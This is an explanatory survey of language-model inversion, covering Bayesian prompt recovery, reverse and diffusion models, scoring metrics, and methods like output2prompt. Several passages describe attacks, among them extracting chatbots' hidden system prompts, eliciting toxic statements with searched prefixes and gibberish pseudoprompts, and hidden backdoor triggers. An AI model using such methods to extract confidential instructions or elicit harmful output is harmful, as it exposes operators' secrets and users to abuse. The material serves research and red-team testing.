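# Inverting language models: working back from an output to the input that produces it

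## What inverting a language model means

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Inverting one means starting from its output, such as an answer, and working back to the input that produced it, or to another input that would have produced the same output. The model being inverted is the *target model*. If a second model proposes the inputs, it is the *inverse model*.

*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the reasons for inverting a model. Attackers can use inversion to steal the hidden instructions that a company puts in front of a chatbot's conversations, or to extract users' personal details. Defenders can use it to look for backdoors, which are phrases that trigger bad behaviour somebody planted during training. Developers hope to start from an output the model must not produce and find the prompts that cause it while there is still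 time to retrain the model. In ordinary testing, they try prompts and see whether anything goes wrong.

### From prompt to answer

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A *prompt* is the text a model is given to continue or respond to. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a simplified vocabulary of four words, where "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software chooses one of these, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

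The model computes probabilities from the prompt by doing arithmetic on vectors. It first turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. (Separate embedding models produce a single vector for a whole sentence or document.) The token embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector at every token position. These intermediate vectors are called *hidden states*. According to the lecture notes *Transformers*, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

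The model uses the last hidden state to compute one raw score, a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by the total. In the four-word example, the logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5.

Choosing the token is a separate step from computing the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and Jurafsky and Martin describe it as the usual method for large models because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Temperature is a setting that divides the logits before the softmax. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10 the four words are almost equally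 likely.

A single run therefore produces several things one might try to invert, and they carry very different amounts of information. A token of GPT-3's text shows only which of 50,257 options was chosen, while the logits give a separate number for every option.

### Why an answer has no single inverse

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an output that is just the word "Bogota" and suggests that the prompt asked for the capital of Colombia. That is a sensible guess, but the prompt could also have been a crossword clue, a request for a city in the Andes, or an instruction to write the word "Bogota".

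Longer answers narrow the field without closing it. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, gave their inverse model a long answer about finding out what competitors charge, and drew seven candidate prompts from it. One was the original, word for word. Another asked what tactics a company could use to find a competitor's pricing strategy, which is nearly the same question, while others drifted off towards market research. They define the thing to look for as a set:

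X_y = { x : S(P(·|x), y) ≤ ε }

The inverse of an observed output y is the set of all prompts x whose responses differ from y by at most a tolerance ε, under a measure of difference S. The researcher has to choose both S and ε, and a larger ε includes more prompts.

Sampling also makes inversion harder, because one prompt can produce many outputs. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the model as a random function and the observed text as a single draw from it, which may be an unusual one. Greedy decoding removes this problem, but as Skapars and colleagues point out, different prompts can still produce the same text. Access to logits helps much more, because different prompts give different hidden states and, it seems, different logits.

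### The Bayesian inverse

If no function returns *the* prompt, one can still ask how probable each candidate is. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(x|y) = P(y|x) P(x) / P(y)

P(y|x), the likelihood, is the probability that the target model produces y when given x. P(x) is the *prior over prompts*, how probable each prompt is before the output is known. P(x|y) is the *posterior over prompts*, how probable each prompt is once the output is known. P(y) is the overall probability of y, which is the sum of P(y|x)P(x) over all prompts. *LEDOM* (2025), which trains a model to predict text from right to left, also uses Bayes' rule to relate the forward and backward directions.

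Suppose there are only three possible prompts. A is a common question that rarely produces the output y, B is a less common question that produces y fairly often, and C is a string of gibberish that almost always produces y.

| Prompt | Prior P(x) | Likelihood P(y\|x) | Product | Posterior P(x\|y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 31% |
| B | 0.0999 | 0.2 | 0.01998 | 69% |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.000099 | 0.3% |

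The products add up to about 0.029, so y appears on about 2.9% of prompts. Out of 10,000 prompts, 9,000 are A and yield y about 90 times, 999 are B and yield it about 200 times, and one is C and yields it once. B is therefore the best guess for the prompt that produced y, though it is wrong about three times in ten. Maximum likelihood selects C, because C makes y most probable, but that guess is almost always wrong. A is the most common prompt, but it is also a worse guess than B.

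Prompts like C exist. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024) looked for inputs that would make GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, produce the sentence "Your face is ugly". A direct request for an insult gave that sentence a probability of 0.000 to three decimal places. The prompt "Your face is pretty" raised this to about six in a million. Their search algorithm found a jumble of English fragments and stray symbols that gave a probability of 0.391. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) trace such *pseudoprompts*, unreadable strings that still work, to methods that maximise P(y|x) and leave out P(x).

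Putting the prior back requires a source for it other than the target model, which supplies P(y|x) but no record of what people type. Nando Tezoh and colleagues use the probability a language model assigns to the text of the question. This is a good measure of whether a string reads like ordinary language, but a poor measure of how often a hospital's patients or a bank's customers would send it. The prior can also change while the target model stays the same. If somebody posted C on a forum and it grew to 5% of traffic, with B also at 5% and A still at 90%, the posterior for C would go from 0.3% to 72%.

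### Recovering a prompt and eliciting an output

"Inversion" refers to two different tasks. *Prompt recovery* means reconstructing the input that actually produced an observed output. *Elicitation* means finding any input that makes the target model produce a chosen output or behaviour, whether or not anyone has used that input. In the example, B is the best guess for recovery and C is the best result for elicitation.

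Skapars and colleagues consider a developer who reads a complaint that a quiz model has insulted somebody's children. The complaint quotes the output but leaves out the prompt, and it may be a forgery. They define exact inversion as finding the original input x, and weak inversion as finding any input x′ that makes the output y at least as likely, so that P(y|x′) ≥ P(y|x). On 30 short conversations, their best search achieved weak inversion up to 99% of the time and never achieved exact inversion. It started from a copy of the output and added odd text around it, which was apparently enough to make the model repeat the output. A developer who found such a string would learn that the model can produce the insult, but not whether an ordinary quiz question ever led to it.

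The two tasks do have a mathematical link. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, begin with pure elicitation, the search for the x that maximises P(y|x). They then train an inverse model q(x|y) to maximise, on average over the prompts it proposes,

log P(y|x) − β₁ log q(x|y) + β₂ log P(x)

The middle term rewards variety among the proposals, and the last rewards fluent text. With both weights at zero, the best q puts all its probability on prompts like C. With both at one, the expression equals log P(y) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the posterior. That divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are the same, so the best q is the posterior. Weights between zero and one mix the two aims. P(x) is again the target model's own probability for the text, so it has the weakness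 already described.

### The forward check

Anyone who can run the target model can test a proposed prompt by running the model on it and checking whether it produces the known output. This *forward check* takes much less compute than searching for the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, but testing one takes a single run. An inverse model can therefore be useful even if most of its proposals are wrong. If 99 of its 100 proposals fail, 100 runs are enough to identify the one that works.

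For elicitation, one pass is enough, because it shows that the prompt can produce the output, however the prompt was found. Recovery is harder to confirm. In the three-prompt example, C passes 99 runs out of 100 but is almost never the source. A is the source of nearly a third of all the y's but fails 99 runs out of 100, and a tester would need to run it about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing y at least once. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can avoid the repeated runs by placing y after the prompt and multiplying the probabilities of y's tokens, which gives P(y|x) directly.

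Checking a candidate prompt against logits is stricter than checking it against text. When Skapars and colleagues compared logits, any candidate that reproduced them was the original prompt. They had no such guarantee with text alone. They also show that earlier methods proposed some prompts that fail to reproduce even the text, an error the check catches immediately. But the check can only assess prompts it is given. If a search finds nothing, there may be no such prompt, or the search may have missed it.

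### What counts as a model's own inverse

Researchers have built at least three different things that could be called a language model serving as its own inverse. The idea is appealing because the model already relates prompts to answers.

The simplest method leaves the target model's *weights*, the numbers fixed by training, unchanged. It gives the model an output and takes whatever the model generates as a guess at the input. When Ye and colleagues fed outputs back into GPT-2 without asking for the prompt, the guesses scored 4.75 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. That score is very poor, but it is weak evidence about how a current chatbot would respond to a direct request for the prompt, because GPT-2 had no training in following instructions and received no such request.

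Masked diffusion language models fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, so the same weights can score an input given an output as readily as the reverse. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) uses this to score a task given an agent's action. Treating the score as a posterior requires assuming that the model's forward and backward probabilities obey Bayes' rule, which the paper calls an idealisation. There is some reason to doubt this assumption. Nando Tezoh and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Goyal and colleagues that the blank-filling probabilities of an older, related family of models are not consistent with any single joint distribution.

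Another option is to train the same weights further on reversed pairs, where the answer comes first and the model predicts the prompt. Nando Tezoh and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion weights, reversing the order of all the tokens in a set of questions and answers.

One can instead train a separate model on text the target has produced. Suhail and colleagues' inverse model has the same design as one of their targets, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, but starts from random weights and learns about the target only from the target's outputs.

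In the strict sense, *self-inversion* covers the prompted target and the retrained target, but not the separate model, however similar its design. If the target recovers a prompt with its weights unchanged, those weights already contained the information needed. After further training, some of that information may have come from the reversed pairs. A separate model's success shows only that the target's outputs reveal their prompts.

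### How researchers score an inversion

Most common scores compare the proposed prompt with the original. Morris and colleagues used four, which later work has mostly kept. *Exact match* is the percentage of prompts recovered with every token right and in order. It is the only one of the four that confirms full recovery, but it gives no credit for a near miss, so a prompt with one wrong comma scores the same as a prompt on the wrong topic.

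*Token F1* measures shared vocabulary as the harmonic mean of precision, the share of proposed tokens that occur in the original, and recall, the share of original tokens that occur in the proposal. It ignores order, so "the man bit the dog" scores a perfect 100 against "the dog bit the man". *BLEU* accounts for order by counting matching runs of tokens, usually up to four long, and penalises proposals that are too short. The two sentences about the dog have no run of three words in common, so BLEU in its plain form gives them zero. It can also give zero to a good paraphrase of the original prompt, even though the paraphrase may lead the model to the same answer.

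*Cosine similarity* is meant to detect paraphrase. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100. Even unrelated text can score well above zero. In the slander study, random strings scored about 70 against the real prompts, with a BLEU of 0. Morris and colleagues used the same embedding model, and their inverter that worked from text alone reached a cosine similarity of 90 and a token F1 of 65 without recovering one prompt exactly. A score of 90 therefore means roughly that the recovered prompt is on the right subject. Exact recovery is possible with more information. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) raised it from 17% to 60% in one test that used next-token probabilities.

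Which method does better can depend on the score. Suhail and colleagues report an exact-match score of 64.8 for their method and 25.4 for an earlier one called output2prompt, but output2prompt scores higher on cosine similarity, 89.4 to 86.1. Scores with the same name may also not be comparable between papers. An exactly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100, so on the usual definitions the average F1 can't be lower than the exact-match rate. Suhail and colleagues report a lower F1 for their method, 63.6 against 64.8, and the gap is wider for output2prompt, so at least one of the two scores must not follow the usual definition.

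Elicitation needs a different score, because there may be no original prompt to compare with. The usual one is the *log-probability of the target output*, log P(y|x), which is the sum of the log-probabilities of y's tokens. Values closer to zero are better. In the three-prompt example, A scores −4.6, B −1.6 and C −0.01. Like maximum likelihood, this score doesn't reflect whether anyone would send the prompt. Prompts that contain the answer can also score very well. Li and colleagues found that some of their training runs settled on little more than "repeat after me" followed by the target sentence, which reveals almost nothing about the target model. The score also measures only the exact wording of y, so an equally harmful answer in other words doesn't improve it. For behaviours that can be worded in many ways, Li and colleagues have another model judge whether each answer fits a written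 description, so the judge's mistakes affect the score.

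## Models trained to predict text from right to left

Bayes' rule defines the posterior over prompts, but computing it with an ordinary language model is hard because P(y), the probability of the output, is a sum over every possible prompt. Sampling a prompt from the posterior is no easier. A *reverse language model* avoids the sum by learning to predict each token from the tokens that follow it. Given an output, it generates the preceding text one token at a time, from right to left.

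### Two ways to factorise a text

An ordinary model works out the probability of a text by multiplying the probability of each token given everything to its left:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂|x₁) · P(x₃|x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A reverse model starts from the other end:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(xₙ) · P(xₙ₋₁|xₙ) · … · P(x₁|x₂, …, xₙ)

Both equations are exact for any distribution of texts, by the chain rule of probability. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with the 81 multiplication facts from 1 × 1 = 01 to 9 × 9 = 81, all equally likely. For 3 × 4 = 12 read from left to right, each factor is one of nine equally likely digits, and the factors determine both digits of the product, so the probability is 1/9 × 1/9 × 1 × 1 = 1/81. From right to left, 12 of the 81 facts end in a 2, and 4 of those have a 1 before the 2. One of those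 four has 4 as its second factor, and its first factor must be 3, so the probability is 12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/81.

Reading backwards also solves a small inversion problem. After the "12", four questions remain (2 × 6, 6 × 2, 3 × 4 and 4 × 3), each with probability 1/4. This is the posterior over questions, and the right-to-left factorisation gives it directly, without Bayes' rule.

In training, a model's *loss* on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, measured in units called nats. Added up over a text, the losses equal minus the logarithm of the whole text's probability, which is about 4.39 nats for 3 × 4 = 12 in either direction. Averaged over all texts, the loss is

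L = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where P is the true distribution of texts, Q is the model's, H(P) is the entropy of the texts, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A perfect learner has Q = P, so the divergence is zero and the loss is H(P) whichever way it reads. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) proves the same for any fixed order of the tokens. It also points out that a model trained in one order does not explicitly learn the conditional probabilities that another order needs. Even a perfect forward model would therefore have to compute that long sum to find a prompt's posterior probability.

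Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models*, goes further and argues that reversed text poses the same training problem as the original, so matched training runs should have indistinguishable learning curves. The proof does not establish this, because it reverses both the text and the causal mask, which hides the tokens still to come, so the model still predicts each token from the same neighbours. A model trained on reversed text in practice keeps the ordinary mask and has to learn different conditional probabilities, which could be harder to learn even though the ideal loss is the same.

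### The gap that real models show

Predicting text from right to left seems to be slightly harder than predicting it from left to right. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in reading order, on about 27 billion tokens of web text. With 405 million parameters (weights), the English models reached a loss of 2.88 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards, a gap of 0.76%. In French the gap was 2.65%. On average, the forward model gave the correct token about 2% more probability than the backward model in English, and about 8% more in French.

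The differences were small, but the forward models did better in all eight languages of the main experiments, and again in Tagalog, Hebrew and Arabic. The gap grew as the models read longer stretches of text, from 16 tokens up to 512, and it also grew with model size. With only 4.9 million parameters, the backward English model was 0.33% better. The tokeniser could have caused the gap, because its vocabulary comes from text in its normal order. To test this, Papadopoulos and colleagues reversed Greek and French text letter by letter and built a new tokeniser from the result. The models that read in the natural direction kept the same advantage.

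In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model with the design of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 from random weights on both forward and reversed text. The two loss curves were almost identical. For individual texts, the difference between the losses centred on zero, and more than half the texts were easier to predict backwards. These results may still be compatible with a small advantage for forward prediction, since a gap of 0.02 nats would be hard to see on a plotted curve, and learning both directions at once may have improved backward prediction.

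Yu and colleagues also found that forward loss stayed roughly level throughout a text, while backward loss fell as the model processed more of it. This matters for prompt recovery because a reverse model reaches the prompt last, after it has processed the whole answer, when its predictions are best. These were ordinary documents, though, and conversations may behave differently.

A model trained only to predict text from left to right does not automatically learn to predict it from right to left. When Yu and colleagues continued training the released Llama 2 on reversed text, its loss on that text began high and fell quickly, but stayed above the forward loss.

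A perfect learner would show no gap between the two directions, so the gap must come from something that real models have difficulty representing or learning. Papadopoulos and colleagues show how this can happen using 100 million strings, each made of two prime numbers below 100,000 followed by their product. Predicting the strings forwards requires multiplication, while predicting them backwards requires factoring, which nobody knows how to do quickly for large numbers. The ideal loss is 17.64 nats per string in both directions, but the forward model reached 22.2 and the backward model about 30. Although the product fully determines the two primes, the backward model extracted less than one bit of information about the larger prime from it.

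Ordinary prose doesn't involve much factoring, so they add an explanation based on *sparsity*. If each bit of one string depends on only a few bits of another, each bit of the second usually depends on many bits of the first, and such dense relationships were harder for their models to learn. People may favour ways of speaking that a listener can pick up through a few small changes to what they already know, which would make language sparser in the forward direction. In tests on strings of bits, forward models adapted slightly better to small changes in a rule they had already learned, but extending this result to English and French is conjecture.

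The words to the left of a token are on average as informative about it as the words to the right, because by the chain rule the uncertainties add up to H(P) in both directions. The simpler explanation in *LEDOM*, that the left words are more informative on average, therefore can't be right as stated. The left context can be easier for a model to *use*, but why it would be easier still needs explaining.

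*LEDOM* is more useful on when inversion should be easy:

H(Y|X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(X)

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the answer given the prompt, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the prompt given the answer. If answers vary more than prompts, as when one-line requests produce essays, predicting the prompt from the answer is easier than the reverse. Multiplication facts are the opposite case, because the 81 questions have fewer distinct answers. Reading direction makes a difference of a few per cent, but the length and variety of the prompt and answer can matter far more.

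### Training and running a reverse model

Building a reverse model requires almost no changes to the standard training process. The developer splits the training text into tokens as usual, reverses their order without changing the spelling of each token, and trains an ordinary transformer to predict the next token of the reversed sequence. For example, "What is the capital of Colombia? Bogota" becomes "Bogota ? Colombia of capital the is What".

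To invert an output, the user tokenises it, reverses the order of the tokens, lets the model continue the sequence, then reverses the whole sequence and converts it back to text. A model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, includes a few lines of code that do this with a reverse version of Pythia, a family of small open models. The example input is "but I told him, the cheese was the best", and the model generates text to come before it. Running the model again with sampling gives another candidate.

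The model can also score a prompt from another source. The user puts the prompt before the answer, reverses the whole text, and multiplies the probabilities the model gives the prompt's tokens. The product is the model's estimate of P(x|y).

A reverse model is usually a separate network from the forward one, but *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to train one network in both directions. The method keeps each training text as written with probability ρ, reverses it otherwise, and adds a marker at the start to indicate the direction. Such a network could generate candidate prompts for its own outputs. However, the training doesn't force its forward and backward probabilities to obey Bayes' rule exactly, so its backward guesses could still be inconsistent with its forward behaviour.

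### A search for the text before a toxic statement

Early work used reverse models to elicit bad behaviour from forward models. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023) trained a reverse model with 160 million parameters and gave it toxic statements, to find prefixes that would make a forward model continue with those statements.

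They searched for a prefix after which the forward model, Pythia-160m, would give the toxic statement a high probability. They used a beam search, which builds candidates one token at a time and keeps only the most promising few at each step. The reverse model made the search manageable by narrowing the vocabulary at each step to tokens that were likely to come before the toxic statement, and the forward model was used to test whether a prefix worked.

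GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), then the leading method for such attacks, uses the target model's gradients to choose replacements for the tokens of a prompt. The reverse model's prefixes gave the toxic statements a higher probability on Pythia-160m than GCG's did. They were also more likely to work on Llama 2, which was not used in the search.

That transfer is some evidence that the prefixes work because they often come before toxic statements in ordinary text, which should make any model trained on similar text more likely to produce such statements. A string that GCG has fitted to one network's gradients may instead exploit a peculiarity of that network. Pfau and colleagues describe reverse prediction as inherently difficult, but found that it produced natural-language prompts more effectively than gradient methods.

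Pythia-160m was tiny even by 2023 standards and had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so getting it to produce toxic text is much easier than getting a current chatbot to do so. The result is better evidence that the method outperforms GCG than that it would work against a model with safety training.

### Ranking answers by the questions they suggest

A reverse model can also help with ordinary question answering. After a forward model writes several answers to a question, the reverse model can estimate how probable the question is given each answer, and one can prefer the answers that make the question more probable. *LEDOM* credits the idea to Varun and colleagues, who used a small reverse model, or time-reversed language model (TRLM), to choose among a forward model's answers without human labels. They trained one such model from scratch on reversed tokens, and it could both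 score questions and generate them from an answer.

Given a question about why a car won't start, the forward model might assign a probability of 0.02 to a vague answer, "It could be several things", and 0.01 to a specific answer about a corroded battery terminal, so it ranks the vague answer higher. But the vague answer fits many questions and has an overall probability of 0.01, compared with 0.00001 for the specific one. By Bayes' rule, seeing the vague answer makes the question twice as probable as before, and seeing the specific answer makes it a thousand times as probable.

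*LEDOM* combines the two scores with a weight λ between zero and one:

log R = (1 − λ) log P(y|x) + λ log P(x|y)

Applying Bayes' rule to the second term gives

log R = log P(y|x) − λ log P(y) + λ log P(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it can't affect the ranking. This leaves the forward score minus a penalty for answers that are common regardless of the question. With λ at one half, the battery answer beats the vague one by about 16 to 1.

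The score still doesn't measure whether an answer is true, because a wrong answer can be just as specific as a right one. For example, "the alternator belt has snapped" points back to the same question even if it is wrong. *LEDOM* includes a proof that the combined score penalises invented reasoning, but the proof assumes that the reverse model gives the question a lower probability after invented reasoning than after correct reasoning. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, which has to be tested by experiment.

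The experiments used a much larger reverse model than Pfau's. The two LEDOM models have two billion and seven billion parameters and learned from 435 billion tokens: 284 billion of general text, 102 billion of mathematics and 48 billion of code. For comparison, the researchers trained forward models with the same design on the same data. The reverse models learned more slowly and finished with a higher loss.

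The reverse models also did worse on most standard tests. On trivia questions, the larger one scored 39.06% against 57.28% for its forward counterpart, and on school mathematics 1.74% against 16.83%. But the tests gave the model a reversed question first and asked it for a reversed answer, so in normal reading order the answer came before the question. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the model finds questions for answers, which is its natural direction. In one example of that task, LEDOM received a calculation that someone who eats 3 eggs a day eats 21 in a week, and wrote a question asking how many eggs Alyssa's cat eats in a week at three a day.

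For the ranking test, the researchers trained LEDOM further on mathematical reasoning. Three forward mathematics models of seven or eight billion parameters wrote 64 answers to every problem, and the researchers used the combined score to select one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first with a single greedy answer and then with the selected answer.

| Forward model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
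|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 42.0 → 43.6 | 81.8 → 84.1 | 10.0 → 13.3 | 12.5 → 27.5 |
| QwenMath | 78.0 → 80.8 | 95.6 → 96.1 | 16.7 → 23.3 | 55.0 → 57.5 |
| OpenMath2 | 64.0 → 65.0 | 89.8 → 91.0 | 10.0 → 16.7 | 40.0 → 40.0 |

No score fell, and most rose a little. The largest gains were on the two competition tests, which have few problems. QwenMath solved seven of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, up from five. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the gains were between 1 and 2.8 percentage points.

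The experiment also does not show how much of the gain comes from reading backwards. The researchers compared the selected answers with the greedy answer and with a random choice among the 64, which usually did worse than the greedy one. They did not compare the selected answers with the one to which the forward model gave the highest probability. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the forward probability, which is part of the combined score. They also did not compare the method with models trained to score solutions, which need labelled examples.

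### Filling in an earlier passage with a diffusion model

Masked diffusion models have no fixed reading order. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one called LLaDA with eight billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text, they picked a random proportion, hid roughly that share of the tokens, and trained the model to predict the hidden tokens from all the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, LLaDA starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions (often the most confident), blanks out the rest, and repeats. The blanks can go anywhere, so a user can place a known answer after them, and the same procedure fills in a passage that could have come before it. The user has to choose the number of blanks, which means guessing roughly how long the prompt was.

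Nie and colleagues tested both directions with 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. Given one line, LLaDA produced the next one 48.8% of the time and the previous one 42.4% of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that writes from left to right, scored 82.7% and 34.3%. GPT-4o's steep drop resembles the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". LLaDA's results are more balanced, but partly because it was much worse at producing the next line. It beat GPT-4o on previous lines by only about eight points.

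The version of LLaDA in that test had also gone through a second stage of training, which taught it to follow instructions using 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses. Nie and colleagues hid tokens only in the responses, so this stage trained LLaDA to predict responses from prompts but not prompts from responses. To train it to recover prompts, one could hide tokens in the prompts as well.

### What usually comes before, and what the target responds to

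The most serious limitation of a reverse model trained on general text is that it learns about the text rather than about any particular target model. Its estimate of the posterior is proportional to

P_text(y|x) · P_text(x)

where P_text(y|x) is how often y follows x in the training text. Prompt recovery needs

P_target(y|x) · P_users(x)

with the target model's own behaviour as the first factor and the prompts that its users send as the second. Either factor can be wrong.

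LEDOM, a model trained to predict text from right to left, wrote detailed instructions for making a fictional drug when given a closing line that congratulates the reader on having learned to make drugs. Instructions are what one would expect before such a line in a document, but a developer whose chatbot had produced that line would want to know what the user asked. Further training on questions and answers, which Nando Tezoh and colleagues gave their reverse model, can make a model write the question instead.

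It doesn't correct the first factor. Li and colleagues say they train an inverse model on data from their target because they want to invert that specific model, whereas Pfau's reverse model inverts natural language in general. The two may be close for a model that has only been pretrained, because such a model learns to imitate ordinary text. If the reverse model has learned from similar text, what usually precedes a toxic statement in that text should also tend to make the pretrained model produce it. Later training makes the two differ more. For example, "I can't help with that" follows requests for lifts, loans and favours in novels and emails, but a chatbot often produces it in response to a request that its developers trained it to refuse.

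A backdoor is the extreme case. Suppose somebody has trained a target model to produce a certain insult whenever the prompt contains an odd phrase about lighthouses. The phrase has no connection with the insult in ordinary text, so a general reverse model is unlikely to propose it. If the reverse model gives the phrase a probability of one in a billion, a tester would have to draw about a billion candidates to see it once. Once the phrase was drawn, the forward check would confirm it immediately.

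A general reverse model is of limited help in finding unwanted behaviours before release, because it is best at finding prompts that would make almost any model misbehave and worst at finding what is peculiar to the model under test. A search can reduce the problem by starting from a reverse model's proposal and changing it according to the target's own probabilities. Nando Tezoh and colleagues do this, and note that the starting question reads fluently even when it gives the wanted answer a fairly low probability. The more direct remedy is to train the reverse model on a large number of the target's own outputs, so that it learns what comes before a passage written by that model.

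## Recovering a prompt from the text of the answer

Someone who wants to recover a prompt often has only the output text. Most commercial chatbots hide their logits and weights, and a screenshot of a bad answer contains neither. Skapars and colleagues say that no existing method reliably recovers a prompt from the output text alone, and most published results support this. Methods that attempt it use different sources of information about the target model: thousands of example prompts with their answers, what a chatbot has learned about the things people generally ask, the target's weights, or text sampled from the target.

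### Learning from many answers to one prompt

In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained T5, a pretrained text model from Google, to predict a prompt from one sampled answer. But one answer often leaves out part of the question. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) quotes three answers that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat gave to the same question about nonrenewable resources. All three name coal. One begins "Of the options given", which shows that the prompt listed options. Another calls coal option D, although the prompt listed only three options, without letters.

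Several answers to the same hidden prompt are more informative than one because their likelihoods multiply:

P(x|y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ P(x) · P(y₁|x) · … · P(yₙ|x)

In the three-prompt example, a single y gave B a 69% probability of being the source. If the same hidden prompt produces y twice in a row, that probability rises to about 96%, because B yields y twenty times as often as A and is a thousand times as common as C. No number of extra answers can distinguish two prompts that lead to the same distribution of answers.

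Zhang and colleagues built a method called output2prompt on this idea. It collects 64 answers to each hidden prompt, sampled at a temperature of 1.5 so that they differ, and passes them to a two-part transformer called an encoder-decoder. The encoder turns each answer into hidden states, the method joins the hidden states of all 64 answers end to end, and the decoder uses them to write the prompt from left to right. Zhang and colleagues started from a pretrained T5 with 222 million parameters and trained it on 30,000 prompts with their answers.

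The encoder reads each answer separately to save memory. A transformer compares every token with every other, so reading 64 answers of 64 tokens together takes about 16.8 million comparisons in each layer, while reading them separately takes about 262,000. But an encoder that read all the answers together recovered more prompts exactly, 25.0% compared with 21.1%.

That 21.1% comes from 1,000 test prompts drawn from the same collection as the training prompts. The token F1 was 79.5 and the cosine similarity 96.7, so most of the recovered prompts were close to the originals. Using 256 answers instead of 64 hardly helped. Prompts from other sources were much harder to recover. On ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, almost no prompt was recovered exactly and the BLEU score was 2.5. A little further training on ShareGPT prompts raised the BLEU score only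 to 7.5.

Output2prompt can also target a chatbot's hidden instructions, or *system prompt*. The attacker sends the chatbot ordinary requests, such as one for 16 short sentences describing itself, and applies output2prompt to the replies. The BLEU score was 36.8 on artificial system prompts like those in the training data, but 6.4 on 29 real ones from OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers customised chatbots.

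Zhang and colleagues also describe a system prompt that their method, output2prompt, would get wrong. It tells a chatbot to act as a historical analyst, but to become a futuristic technologist if the user enters the word "CHANGE". If the user asks only ordinary questions, all 64 answers come from the historian, and output2prompt would recover only the historian's instructions. A better inverter wouldn't help, because those 64 answers are equally probable with or without the hidden clause. By Bayes' rule, the choice between the two prompts then depends only on their prior probabilities, and the simpler prompt usually has the higher one. A tester who wants to find hidden behaviour this way needs at least one answer in which the behaviour appears.

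### Guessing and checking with a chatbot

An easier method is to show a chatbot the answer and ask what the prompt was. When only one answer is available, this works about as well as output2prompt. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4o four worked examples, and it recovered 4.3% of prompts exactly, against 4.0% for output2prompt. *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on answers from GPT-4. GPT-4o mini, with no training for the task, reached a BLEU score of 38, compared with 26 for output2prompt and 59 for a T5 model that the researchers trained to invert single answers. The chatbots in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably guess better.

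Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, add a forward check and a loop, still without training anything. Their method shows GPT-3.5 five answers to the hidden prompt and asks for five candidate prompts. It runs each candidate once and compares the new answer with each of the five originals using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. The candidate's score combines its average match with its best match:

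s = (mean + max) / 2

The best match counts separately because a good prompt may give an answer close to only one of the five originals. GPT-3.5 then describes how each new answer differs from the originals and uses that description to rewrite the candidate. The method keeps the five best candidates, old or new, runs the cycle five times, and returns the candidate with the highest score.

GPT-3.5 can more easily separate the request from the details of a particular reply when it is given five answers to the same prompt. When it had only one answer about start-up ideas, it included "customer service", "data analytics" and "cybersecurity" in its guess at the prompt, although all three came from the answer. It left them out when it had five answers.

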